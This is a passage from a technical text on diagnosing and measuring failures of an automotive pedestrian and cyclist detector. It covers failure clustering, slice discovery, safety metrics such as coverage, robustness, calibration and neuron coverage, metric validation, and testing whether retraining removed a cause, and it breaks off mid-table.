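The remaining gap may have causes other than the bicycles. With only two size bands, cyclists may still be smaller on average within each band, and narrower bands would show whether they are. Cyclists may also be out at dusk or behind parked cars more often. Engineers can adjust for each of these in the same way, but the groups soon become too small. Ten attributes with two values each would divide the 1,000 cyclists into as many as 1,024 groups. The Lamarr Institute similarly warns that poor performance for one attribute may come from several attributes interacting, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

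Adjustment also can't correct for factors nobody recorded. A more direct test is to record the same person at the same place and distance, in the same light, once on foot and once on a bicycle. Repeating this with many people and places would isolate the effect of the bicycle, including the change in posture from riding it.

### Clustering failures by heatmap

Grouping failures by recorded attributes works only if someone recorded the relevant one. Clustering avoids this requirement by grouping failures by similarity, but people then have to work out what the failures in each cluster share.

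Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed a tool called HUDD for this purpose. It assumes that failures with the same cause have similar heatmaps. The tool works as follows:

1. For every image on which the network fails, it calculates a heatmap of each internal layer, showing how much each artificial neuron contributed to the output.
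2. For each layer, it measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps, as the square root of the summed squared differences between their values.
3. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. It stops when further splitting would no longer make the clusters much more uniform.
4. It keeps the result from the layer with the most uniform clusters.
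5. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster, perhaps five, and decides what they share.

Fahmy and colleagues tested the clusters on three networks that monitor a driver's gaze, eyelids and head position. The images came from simulators, so the researchers knew the settings that produced each one. They listed settings likely to cause failures, such as a gaze direction close to the boundary between two classes. They counted a cluster as matching a likely cause if one of these settings varied much less within the cluster than among all failures and had an average close to a problematic value. For gaze, 13 of 15 clusters matched, as did 8 of 14 for eyelids and 15 of 17 for head position, or 78% overall.

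That figure is generous. For gaze direction, the boundaries are 45° apart, and an average within about 11° of a boundary counted as close. Half of all possible directions meet this condition, so a cluster of eyes looking in roughly the same direction could easily meet it by chance. The tool also clusters only failures, so the clusters would not show whether the network had correctly classified thousands of other images with the same gaze direction.

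In the two unmatched head-position clusters, the faces had visible white teeth, which the training images lacked. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the teeth confused the network because they stand out in greyscale images. The simulator had no setting for visible teeth, so no search of recorded attributes could have found this group. Testing the explanation would require closing the mouths in those images and leaving everything else unchanged.

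### Clustering by appearance

Clustering heatmaps requires access to the network's internals, which a company that buys a finished detector may not have. SAFE, the tool described in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), therefore groups failures by appearance, using features from a separate network already trained to recognise everyday objects. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) presents a third tool, SEDE, which automatically derives expressions for what failure images have in common, so the description doesn't depend entirely on someone's impression of a few pictures.

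In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) compared 99 ways of building such tools. They made six networks fail on images the networks had handled correctly by adding a known cause, such as blur, darkness, a face mask or an unfamiliar object on a car seat. Because each network had succeeded before the change, the added cause passed the but-for test. They then mixed these images with ordinary failures and checked whether the clusters separated the causes.

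The recommended combination extracts features with VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. It compresses the features with a method that keeps similar images close together, then finds dense clusters and treats isolated images as noise. On average, 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same added cause. For 96.7% of the added causes, at least one cluster had that cause in 90% or more of its images.

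Versions that used heatmaps generally did worse in this test. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps don't capture causes that affect the whole image. A network may respond to different parts of two blurred images, so their heatmaps differ even though blur caused both failures. Dusk also affects the whole image, so grouping by heatmap might scatter images of cyclists at dusk across several clusters. Heatmaps may work better for a local cause such as a hidden wheel.

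Clustering also found rare causes less reliably. When Attaoui and colleagues varied how often each cause occurred, the recommended method found all the common ones but only 85% of those that accounted for less than 18% of the failures. No method did well when a cause accounted for less than 5% of failures. If 15 of the 400 misses in the invented test set were cyclists at dusk, they would make up less than 4% of the failures, and clustering could easily miss them even if such misses were dangerous.

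Real failures are a harder test because nobody knows their true causes. For three of the networks, Attaoui and colleagues again used simulator settings that they expected to cause failures. The recommended method found 100% of these supposed causes, and on average 87% of the images in a cluster had the same one. This result isn't comparable with the earlier 96.7% because the requirement was weaker: a cause counted as found if it was the most common one in some cluster. The result also doesn't show that the supposed causes were the real ones.

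Grouping by appearance can also put images together even if the detector failed on them for different reasons. After clustering, engineers should therefore assign correctly handled images to the same clusters and compare failure rates. If the detector finds 97% of the people in a cluster of dusk images, dusk alone explains little about why it missed the rest.

### Automatic discovery of weak subgroups

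Other methods use successes and failures together from the start. Researchers call the groups slices, and the search for groups on which the model performs poorly slice discovery. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes methods that group the images first and then describe the groups from methods that first tag the images with descriptions and then look for combinations of tags with many errors.

Domino, from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, forms the groups first. It represents each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, produced by a network such as CLIP. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, so it places a picture of a cyclist near the word "cyclist". Domino then looks for groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction from the network under test. For an image with embedding z, correct label y and prediction ŷ,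 group j contributes

P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

to the likelihood. The program adds these contributions over all groups and adjusts the groups until the observed images are as probable as possible. A larger γ gives more weight to having the same type of error, and a smaller one to looking alike. To name a group, Domino subtracts the average embedding of its most common class from the group's average. It then chooses the phrase from a long list that best matches the difference.

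Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak subgroups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each weakness came from a rare subclass, a misleading correlation or wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first name it suggested for a subgroup was correct in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of weakness.

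For photographs, using CLIP's embeddings gave results almost 15 points better than using the activations of the network under test. The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a misleading correlation. This makes sense because a network has to represent a feature to rely on it, but may never have learned what distinguishes the rare cases it fails on. If the detector never learned to tell cyclists from other people, clustering its own activations might not separate them either.

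*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a method that usually beat Domino on a public benchmark of 886 settings. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on object detectors, which can miss one person in an image and find all the others. Its program uses a language model to suggest possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on descriptions of the images. A second model, which processes both images and text, scores how well each object fits a suggestion, from 0 to 1. The program keeps a suggestion if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

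To test the program, Zhang and colleagues defined 42 weaknesses from the errors of four detectors and one segmentation network, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. For the detectors, an average of 7.3 of the program's ten highest-ranked objects belonged to the right group, compared with 6.3 for the best competing method. However, the researchers made the task easier by replacing all predictions outside the defined groups with correct ones. A real test set also contains scattered errors that can look like a group by chance.

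### False discoveries

None of these tests measures how often a method reports a weakness that doesn't exist. In Domino's test, every setting contained a real weak subgroup. A real test set may not contain one, and the more groups a method examines, the more will look weak by chance.

Suppose a detector misses 4% of people regardless of their attributes, and a program examines groups of 50 people. The detector should miss two people per group on average, but in about one group in 70 it will miss six or more, a rate of at least 12%. A search through 1,000 such groups would find about 14 that look almost as bad as the cyclists, even though the detector has no real weakness on any of them. A search can easily cover more than 1,000 groups, because 20 yes-or-no attributes give 760 groups defined by two attributes and 9,120 defined by three.

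The best protection is to search one set of images and test the results on another. If engineers recorded 50 new people for each of the 14 groups, each group would have about a 1.4% chance of again having six or more misses, so probably none would. But a group with a true miss rate of 13% would have six or more misses only about two times in three, so engineers need larger samples to detect real weaknesses reliably. They should also record how many groups they searched, because a miss rate of 12% in a group chosen in advance is much stronger evidence than the same rate in the worst of 1,000 groups.

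Zhang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They point out that a high error rate in a group can come from noisy grouping or from a model that wrongly claims an object fits the description, so they look for a rising trend. But their main test calculates the trend separately in many small windows of the data and keeps the steepest one. This is itself a search, so chance could produce some of the trends that pass, and new images are still needed to test them.

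### Names that come too easily

People are good at finding something that a set of pictures has in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the features people find show where a model does badly. They showed 15 people sets of images on which an object-recognition network often failed. Some sets came from Domino or a similar method called PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of failures. Participants described the kinds of images on which they thought the network did badly. The researchers checked each of the 180 descriptions by collecting up to 40 matching images and comparing the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the whole object class.

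Participants were right more often with the two discovery methods than with random failures, so the methods help. But descriptions that fitted more of the pictures were not significantly more likely to be correct, and participants often described the same set differently. These results weaken any evaluation that treats a coherent group as a correct one. For example, all the pictures in a group may show snow, even though the network does just as well on thousands of other snowy pictures.

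In the invented test set, for example, 270 of the 400 misses are people on foot. The detector finds people on foot better than average, and they make up most of the misses only because they are 90% of the people in the test set. Someone who looks at 20 random misses would see 13 or 14 people on foot and might wrongly conclude that the detector has trouble with them.

Several people can describe a cluster independently, with disagreement treated as a warning. Someone who doesn't know which people the detector missed should then apply the description to new images. The same approach works for attributes that nobody recorded. If a cluster suggests that hidden front wheels matter, annotators can mark wheel visibility for all 130 missed cyclists and for 130 randomly chosen cyclists whom the detector found. If the wheel is hidden for 80 of the missed cyclists and 78 of the detected ones, hidden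 wheels probably don't explain the misses.

### Testing for a shared cause

A class with a high miss rate on new images, even after adjustment for size and other known differences, is a real weakness. But the misses in it may have different causes. To find out, engineers can repeat the counterfactual test from the single case on a random sample of the class. The sample has to be random because the cases most similar to the original are also the most likely to give the same result.

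Suppose the analysis of the cyclist at dusk suggested low contrast as the cause of the miss. Engineers draw 30 of the 110 missed small cyclists at random and raise the contrast in each image. The detector then finds 24 of the 30, compared with 2 after an equally large control edit. Low contrast therefore passes the but-for test for most of the sample. This suggests that it contributed to about 88 of the 110 misses, although with a sample of 30 the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 101.

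Engineers should make the same change to images of pedestrians the detector missed. If it then finds 80% of them too, low contrast is a general weakness and doesn't explain why the detector does worse on cyclists, unless cyclists appear in low contrast more often. The reverse test is to lower the contrast in images of cyclists the detector originally found. If it still finds nearly all of them, low contrast causes misses only in combination with something else, and the description of this class of failures is incomplete.

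The six cyclists whom the detector still missed need a separate explanation. If a van hid the front wheel in four of the images, the engineers have a candidate for a second class and can test it in the same way. Some misses may never fit any class. It is better to leave these unexplained than to widen a description until it covers them, because "cyclists in difficult conditions" would fit almost every miss and give the engineers nothing specific to change.

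## Choosing indirect metrics and checking that they predict failures

If low contrast explains most of the missed cyclists, the developer will probably collect more images taken at dusk and retrain the detector. Engineers then want to know whether the new version fails less often. They can count its misses, but when failures are rare, this takes more data than anyone can collect for every version. Indirect metrics need less data, but they are useful only if they predict the failures, and for some popular metrics the evidence that they do is poor.

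### Why counting failures is not enough

Burton starts from the probability that the component does what it should. Let p(i) be the probability that input i occurs in the ODD. A(i) means that the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the car hold for this input, and G(i) is the guarantee that the output meets the requirement. The component is acceptably safe if

(sum of p(i) over inputs with A and G) / (sum of p(i) over inputs with A) ≥ AC

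where AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability of success.

Nobody knows p(i) for open traffic, so developers use the measured failure rate instead:

λ = (number of test inputs with A but without G) / (number of test inputs with A)

They then check whether 1 − λ ≥ AC. This check treats every test input as equally likely. In the invented test set, λ is 4% because 10% of the people are cyclists. In a city where 30% are cyclists, the same detector would miss 6% of people (0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 13%), even though it would still miss 13% of cyclists and 3% of everyone else.

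The average also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. Suppose 100 people each appear in 25 frames, and the detector misses 100 of these 2,500 appearances, or 4%. If it misses each person once, later processing can easily fill the gaps. If it misses four people in all 25 frames, the car never detects them. Burton therefore wants developers to measure the distribution of errors as well as their number, and he sees limited value in the usual summary scores, such as the area under a precision-recall curve.

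Showing that failures are rare also requires a very large sample. Suppose the requirement allows the detector to lose a person completely in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Supporting a rate below p at 95% confidence requires this probability to be at most 5%, so n must be about 3/p (the rule of three). For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this means about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,000.

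The encounters used to measure a detector's miss rate have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames per second records 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but they may show the same few people. The encounters also have to include the dangerous conditions. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a cyclist at dusk, 30,000 encounters include about 30 such cyclists. Even if the detector finds all 30, its miss rate for cyclists at dusk could still be 9.5%. Engineers also have to restart the count each time they retrain the detector.

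### Observable properties in place of the guarantee

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes what developers do instead. They choose a set of observable properties P that they believe to be related to the guarantee G, and estimate how often the component has those properties:

(number of test inputs with A and P) / (number of test inputs with A) ≈ (sum of p(i) over inputs with A and G) / (sum of p(i) over inputs with A)

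The sign ≈ relies on two assumptions, first that an input with the property P usually also satisfies the guarantee G, and second that the test inputs represent the ODD. Better sampling makes the second more likely to hold but has no effect on the first. A developer might know to within 1% how often the detector tolerates a certain amount of sensor noise, and still not know whether noise tolerance is related to missed cyclists. The paper calls the unknown difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the "assurance gap".

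The formula fits properties that engineers can check for each input, such as whether the detector still finds a person after they add noise. It fits properties of a whole data set less well. For example, good coverage of the ODD in the training data can affect the guarantee only through training, which adds another step that can go wrong.

Developers usually combine several properties. In Burton's approach, each property must reach its own target value, and the developer infers from all of them together that the failure rate is low enough. He calls this inference a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible. To that end, he requires that the properties correspond to weaknesses that can cause safety-relevant failures, that the methods measure these properties accurately, and that the results correlate clearly with the failures that remain.

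The share of training images that show cyclists at dusk can fail to predict a detector's miss rate in three ways. If the detector misses cyclists because vans hide their front wheels, the share has no connection to the cause. If the data team labels images by the time on the clock, many of the "dusk" images from June will show full daylight, so the measurement is wrong. Even if the cause and the labels are right, the first 500 images may help a lot and the next 5,000 hardly at all. The metric would then keep rising while the miss rate barely changes.

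### From a type of failure to a metric

Burton's table for a pedestrian detector shows how to arrive at candidates. The version below simplifies his wording.

| Component failure | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Metric for it | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification, too little human oversight | Balanced training set | Coverage of the ODD model | – |
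| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling | Remaining error rate, remaining accuracy rate | – |
| Missed person | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training | Robustness to attacks and other disturbances | Robustness certificates |
| Missed person | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification, too little human oversight | Balanced training set | Coverage of the ODD model | Comparison with other sensor data |
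| False detection | Reliance on irrelevant features | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set | Concept disentanglement | Plausibility checks |
| False detection | Poor generalisation | Change in the input distribution | – | – | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

For most of the measures during operation, the metric is diagnostic coverage, the share of failures of a class that the measure catches.

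The cyclist at dusk could belong in either row for missed people. If slightly lower contrast makes the network miss a cyclist it would otherwise detect, the weakness is a lack of robustness. If the network never learned what cyclists look like in poor light, the weakness is poor generalisation. The two rows lead to different metrics, so choosing a row means making a hypothesis about the cause. Counterfactual tests on single failures are the best way to choose.

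The metrics also measure different things. Robustness is a property of the trained network, so it can show whether the weakness has become smaller. Coverage of the ODD model, a property of the data, shows that the developer applied the remedy, but the network may have learned little from the added images. The last row has no metric for the design stage, presumably because nobody can measure in advance how well a network will cope with an unforeseen change.

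### Coverage of the ODD

In 2020, Sämann and colleagues knew of no solid method for measuring how fully and how densely a data set covers the input space. A common approach is to describe the ODD by attributes with a limited number of values, then count combinations. For combinations of t values, coverage is

Cₜ = (combinations of t values that occur in the data) / (combinations of t values that are possible in the ODD)

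Suppose the model has four attributes (light, weather, road type and occlusion), each with five values. Then 25 well-chosen scenes are enough to include every pair of values from different attributes. To construct them, an engineer numbers each attribute's values from 0 to 4 and goes through all 25 combinations of the first two attributes, a and b. The third attribute gets the value a + b and the fourth a + 2b, with 5 subtracted from any result above 4 until it is 4 or less. Any two of the four numbers then determine the other two, so no pair of values occurs twice. Each scene contains six pairs, so the 25 scenes include all 150 possible pairs.

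| Combinations | Possible | In the 25 scenes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Pairs | 150 | 150 | 100% |
| Triples | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All four values | 625 | 25 | 4% |

A claim of "100% coverage" therefore means little without the value of t. The right t depends on how many conditions must coincide for the detector to fail. If dusk alone causes misses, covering single values is enough to reveal the problem. If the detector fails only when dusk, an unlit road and a hidden wheel occur together, a test set that covers every pair has an 80% chance of not containing that triple.

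The formula also counts a combination as covered after a single image. One image can be enough when testing for failures, but a network rarely learns a condition from one example, so for training data it is better to count only combinations with at least, say, 50 images. The denominator should exclude combinations that can't occur, but every exclusion raises the score, so developers should give a reason for each one.

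Some evidence links this kind of coverage to failures. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that input domain coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. This method uses a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, and counts combinations of those numbers instead of named attributes. It therefore avoids relying on words such as "dusk", which cover very different images. However, the numbers have no names, so a data team can't tell from a gap in coverage what to record. The result also concerns how well test sets reveal faults, not whether a training set with better coverage produces a detector with fewer misses.

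### Robustness to disturbances

The local robustness of a network at an image x is the size of the smallest change that makes it fail:

ε(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the network fails on x + δ

Here δ is the change to the pixels and ‖δ‖ is its size, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. Engineers can rarely calculate ε exactly, but they can find lower and upper bounds for it. A proof that no change smaller than some size causes a failure gives a lower bound. The size of any change that does cause a failure, such as one found by an adversarial attack (a search for a tiny change that fools the network), gives an upper bound.

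A small ε shows that a network is brittle, but a network with a large ε can still fail at dusk, because dimmer light can change pixels much more than attacks typically do. On a scale from 0 to 255, attacks typically change each pixel by no more than a few units, while halving the brightness lowers a pixel value of 200 to 100.

For such cases, engineers can apply a realistic disturbance of strength s and measure

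R(s) = (people found both before and after the disturbance) / (people found before it)

In the invented test set, the detector finds 8,730 people on foot and 870 cyclists. Suppose engineers lower the contrast by a third, and the detector still finds 7,857 of those people on foot (90%) but only 609 of the cyclists (70%). This would fit the suspicion that low contrast affects cyclists more. The choice of disturbance matters more than the formula, and here that choice comes from the analysis of single failures. R ignores everyone the detector missed before the disturbance. A poor detector that finds only large, clear figures can therefore have an excellent R, so the miss rate should be reported with it.

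### Calibration and remaining errors

A detector is calibrated if its scores match its actual success rate. Burton gives the example that of all objects detected with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To measure the deviation, engineers sort the boxes into groups by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of boxes in group b, n is the total number of boxes, and the term between the bars is the absolute difference between the share of correct boxes in the group and the group's average score.

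A model can have an ECE of zero and still be badly calibrated under some conditions. Suppose it gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.8. Of these, 900 come from daylight images, and 765 of them (85%) are correct. The other 100 come from images at dusk, and only 35 are correct. In total, 800 of the 1,000 boxes are correct, so the calibration looks perfect even though the model is severely overconfident at dusk. Engineers should therefore measure calibration separately for each condition in which they suspect a weakness.

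Temperature scaling, the countermeasure in Burton's table, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into confidence values. This lowers an overconfident network's confidence values but doesn't change which class has the highest output, so it corrects no misclassifications. The benefit depends on whether the rest of the system uses the confidence values, for example by withholding doubtful results.

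The remaining error and accuracy rates measure how well that works. For a chosen confidence threshold,

remaining error rate = (wrong results above the threshold) / (all results)

remaining accuracy rate = (correct results above the threshold) / (all results)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 objects, 950 of them correctly. The threshold lets through 900 correct results and 20 wrong ones, so the remaining error rate is 2% and the remaining accuracy rate is 90%. The system withholds the other 8%. Developers have to report both rates, because a system that withholds everything has a remaining error rate of zero.

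All three metrics apply only to results the network produced. If the detector draws no box around a cyclist, there is no score to calibrate and no result to withhold. The metrics are therefore likely to be of little help to a developer worried about the detector missing people.

### Concept disentanglement

A network that has learned to associate guitars with people may report a person where there is only a guitar. Disentanglement metrics measure how far the network keeps such concepts apart. There are several definitions. One simple version compares the concept vectors u and v of two concepts:

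D = 1 − |u · v| / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

D is 1 if the vectors are at right angles and 0 if they point in the same or exactly opposite directions.

A low value of D for "person" and "guitar" is suspicious, but a low value for "bicycle" and "wheel" may be harmless, since nearly every bicycle has wheels. Even a value of 1 doesn't rule out a spurious correlation, because the later layers can add both concepts to the score for "person". D is therefore best used to choose which concepts to test by changing their activations.

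### The dispute over neuron coverage

Neuron coverage has the longest record of attempts to check whether a metric has anything to do with failures. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because almost any image runs almost all of the code. Neuron coverage instead measures how many of the network's neurons at least one test input activates:

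NC(T, t) = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons. Later versions of the metric divide the range of each neuron's output into sections and count how many the tests reach, or count the neurons whose output leaves the range seen in training.

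A coverage metric describes the tests, so even a perfect one would not measure how often the network fails. At best, it could show that the tests are thorough enough for their results to be trusted, but only if test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults.

Researchers soon began to doubt coverage metrics. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that researchers in earlier studies probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributed little. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main result in its title.

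The largest test came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to two standard attack algorithms to reward image changes that activate more neurons. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, including two that steer a car. They calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network for each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, using four thresholds. Only two combinations showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), both for the same small digit-reading network, and 33 showed a negative one. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

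These numbers are slightly weaker evidence against neuron coverage than they appear. Eight of the 64 combinations have no value, so the count should be two out of 56. The added term also gives the attack a second goal, and adding any second goal usually makes an algorithm worse at its first. The attacks succeeded in 65% of cases on average without the term, and in 35% with the term at its largest weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deliberately raising neuron coverage is a bad way to generate tests, but weaker evidence about ordinary test sets that happen to differ in coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making the metric the objective, but don't call it useless.

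Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They generated altered images, separated those that raised coverage from those that didn't, and retrained networks with one kind or the other. If coverage captured something important, the images that raised it should have produced better networks. Across four data sets and nine networks, they found no significant difference in quality. Quality also did not rise steadily as they retrained with data of increasing coverage.

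Supporters of the idea replied that the metric was too crude. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, and how they vary together, without using a threshold. For a layer with m neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all m² variances and covariances. These averages are then summed over the network's layers.

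Kim and colleagues reviewed NLC in 2026 and found that it does not behave like a measure of coverage. Two test inputs that make a neuron output +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so adding tests can lower the measured coverage. Yuan and colleagues had prevented this by ignoring any input that would lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the inputs. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so NLC mostly measures that layer.

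Kim and colleagues also object to how NLC was tested. Yuan and colleagues decided in advance which test sets were better, then checked whether NLC ranked them in that order. They assumed, for example, that ordinary test images are better than slightly altered ones that the network still classifies correctly. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption with 101 deliberately damaged versions of a network. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

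None of these three studies examined a pedestrian detector, and even the 2026 study used image classifiers designed in 2018 or earlier. Someone may still find a version of neuron coverage that works for current detectors. Until then, high neuron coverage is no reason to believe that a test set is thorough, and generating images to increase coverage may well make the tests worse.

### Surprise and changes in the data

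Surprise adequacy, another metric from the same line of research, measures how much an input differs from the training data from the network's point of view. One version estimates how densely the training examples cluster around the input:

S(x) = −log( (1/n) Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) )

The function a gives the activations in a chosen layer, the sum runs over the n training examples xᵢ, and K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two sets of activations are close together. An input far from all training examples has a high S. S has no upper limit, so to measure coverage, developers choose a range of values, divide it into sections and count how many the tests reach.

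Unlike neuron coverage, surprise has a separate value for each input, so engineers can check directly whether the detector misses surprising people more often. But a correlation can appear for uninteresting reasons. Suppose the 1,000 people with the highest surprise in the invented test set include 100 of the 400 misses. Their miss rate is 10%, compared with 3.3% for everyone else, so the metric seems to work well.

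Now suppose 800 of these 1,000 people appear small in the image. In the test set as a whole, the detector misses 290 of 2,400 small figures (12.1%) and 110 of 7,600 large ones (1.4%). From size alone, we would expect about 97 misses among the 800 small figures and 3 among the 200 large ones, which again makes 100. The metric is then only an indirect measure of size, and measuring the height of the box would have been much easier.

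Surprise is also unlikely to catch failures in which the network encodes an unusual input as an ordinary one. For example, if the network turns a cyclist at dusk into features that look just like those of an ordinary dark hedge, the activations are close to those of many training examples, so surprise is low.

The miss rate on data from somewhere else, such as a second city, is a more direct metric because it counts failures, though developers still use it to predict the rate in places they have not tested. It is most informative when they first calculate how the known differences between the cities should affect it. If 30% of the people in the second city's data are cyclists, the detector should miss 6% of people there. If it misses 9%, the other three percentage points must come from something else, perhaps different bicycles, worse street lighting or chance. A developer whose predictions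 hold in several cities has some reason to trust the next prediction. In judging this, each city counts as one observation, no matter how many images it contributes.

### Validating a metric before relying on it

Burton thinks researchers who propose a safety method should show that it measures the intended property and that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures. Few published metrics come with evidence of both for the kind of detector a developer has. The developer therefore has to produce that evidence, and can do so in this order:

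1. Write down which failure class the metric should predict, through which cause, and in which direction. Otherwise a metric that fails for missed cyclists may seem to succeed for something else.
2. Measure the same thing twice. Shuffle the images, ask a second annotator to label them, or repeat the calculation on another sample. If the value changes as much between repetitions as between two versions of the detector, it can't distinguish the versions.
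3. Check whether the metric predicts failures on new data, and compare it with simple alternatives such as size in the image.
4. Change the property on purpose, hold everything else as constant as possible, and see whether the failure rate follows.
5. Set the target value, and state the range in which the metric tracked the failures.
6. Repeat the check for each major release.

The fourth step takes the most resources and is the easiest to skip, because a developer usually already has several versions of the detector and can calculate a correlation from them. But that correlation is weak evidence. With five versions, it must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 12 versions it must exceed 0.58. Successive versions also tend to improve in many ways at once. If each has more data, better labels and a larger network than the last, every metric that rises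 over time will seem to predict fewer misses.

A deliberate change avoids this. Suppose engineers train 12 detectors, three for each of four shares of dusk images among the training images of cyclists. The total number of cyclists stays the same. They then test all 12 on new images of cyclists at dusk:

| Share of dusk images | Average miss rate at dusk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 4% | 15% |
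| 8% | 15% |

If the miss rate varies by about one point between runs with identical data, the drop from 20% to 16% is clear, but the difference between 16% and 15% could be chance. The share of dusk images is then a valid metric up to about 2%. Above that, a higher share is no evidence of fewer misses, and a target of 8% would cost money without making the detector safer. The remaining 15% miss rate must have other causes, and finding them requires analyzing more single failures.

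Metrics that describe a test set need a different comparison. Kim and colleagues recommend building a series of test sets in which each contains the previous one, so that it is clear which is stronger. Engineers can then see how the metric responds to each addition and whether the larger sets expose more faults. Real faults from development would be the best ones to use, but no comprehensive collection of them exists, so engineers have to use deliberately damaged networks instead. Adversarial examples alone are a poor choice because they represent only one kind of failure, and probably not the most common one for a pedestrian detector.

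Validation has to continue after the developer sets a target for the metric, because people then start working towards the number. A data team that needs more dusk images will take them where they are easiest to get, perhaps all from one well-lit street, and the link between the metric and failures that held in the experiment disappears. Direct tests of the safety requirement can reveal this. They are too small to prove a very low failure rate, but *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes them as essential for checking that the chosen properties lead to the required behaviour. If the metric improves over two releases but the miss rate in these tests does not, the developer should stop using the metric as evidence of safety. It may still be good enough for choosing which images a person should look at next.

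## Testing whether a mitigation removed the cause

Suppose the developer believes that the detector misses cyclists because the training set contains too few of them in poor light. The data team records 5,000 new images of cyclists, most of them at dusk, and engineers retrain the detector. If it then misses fewer cyclists, the diagnosis may be right, but any 5,000 new images might have helped as much, or the improvement may come from random variation between training runs. The retrained detector may also miss more pedestrians. To tell these possibilities apart, engineers have to make several decisions before they retrain.

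### Setting up the comparison

1. State the suspected cause and predict what will happen if it is the right one. For example, the new images should prevent misses mainly among cyclists in low contrast, and should make little difference to people on foot. A prediction that the detector will "improve" is too vague to be wrong.
2. Choose a comparison. The old detector alone is not enough, because it differs from the new one in the amount of training data as well as the kind.
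3. Train several detectors on each version of the data, with different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the images.
4. Measure the indirect metric, the target failure class and all other failure classes. The metric shows whether the team applied the remedy, and the failure classes show what it achieved and what it cost.
5. Test all the detectors, including the old one, on images that played no part in the diagnosis or in the choice of new training data.

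Fresh test data matter for two reasons. First, if cyclists were the worst of many groups, chance probably inflated their miss rate, so it would fall on new images even without a remedy. Running the old detector on the new images shows how much of the fall is due to chance. Second, if the team looked for training images that resemble the misses in the old test set, that test set favours the new detector. *DeepGD* (2023), which compares methods of choosing images for retraining, therefore reports accuracy both on the original test set and on generated images that none of the methods had used.

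### The example, person by person

In the invented example, the new images raise coverage of the ODD from 60% to 90%, measured as the share of condition pairs that have at least 50 training images. Suppose the fresh test set has the same make-up as the old one, and the old detector again misses 270 of 9,000 pedestrians and 130 of 1,000 cyclists.

| Group | Missed by old detector | Fixed | New misses | Missed by new detector | McNemar statistic |
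|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 130 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 16 |
| On foot | 270 | 60 | 90 | 300 | 6 |
| All | 400 | 130 | 120 | 390 | 0.4 |

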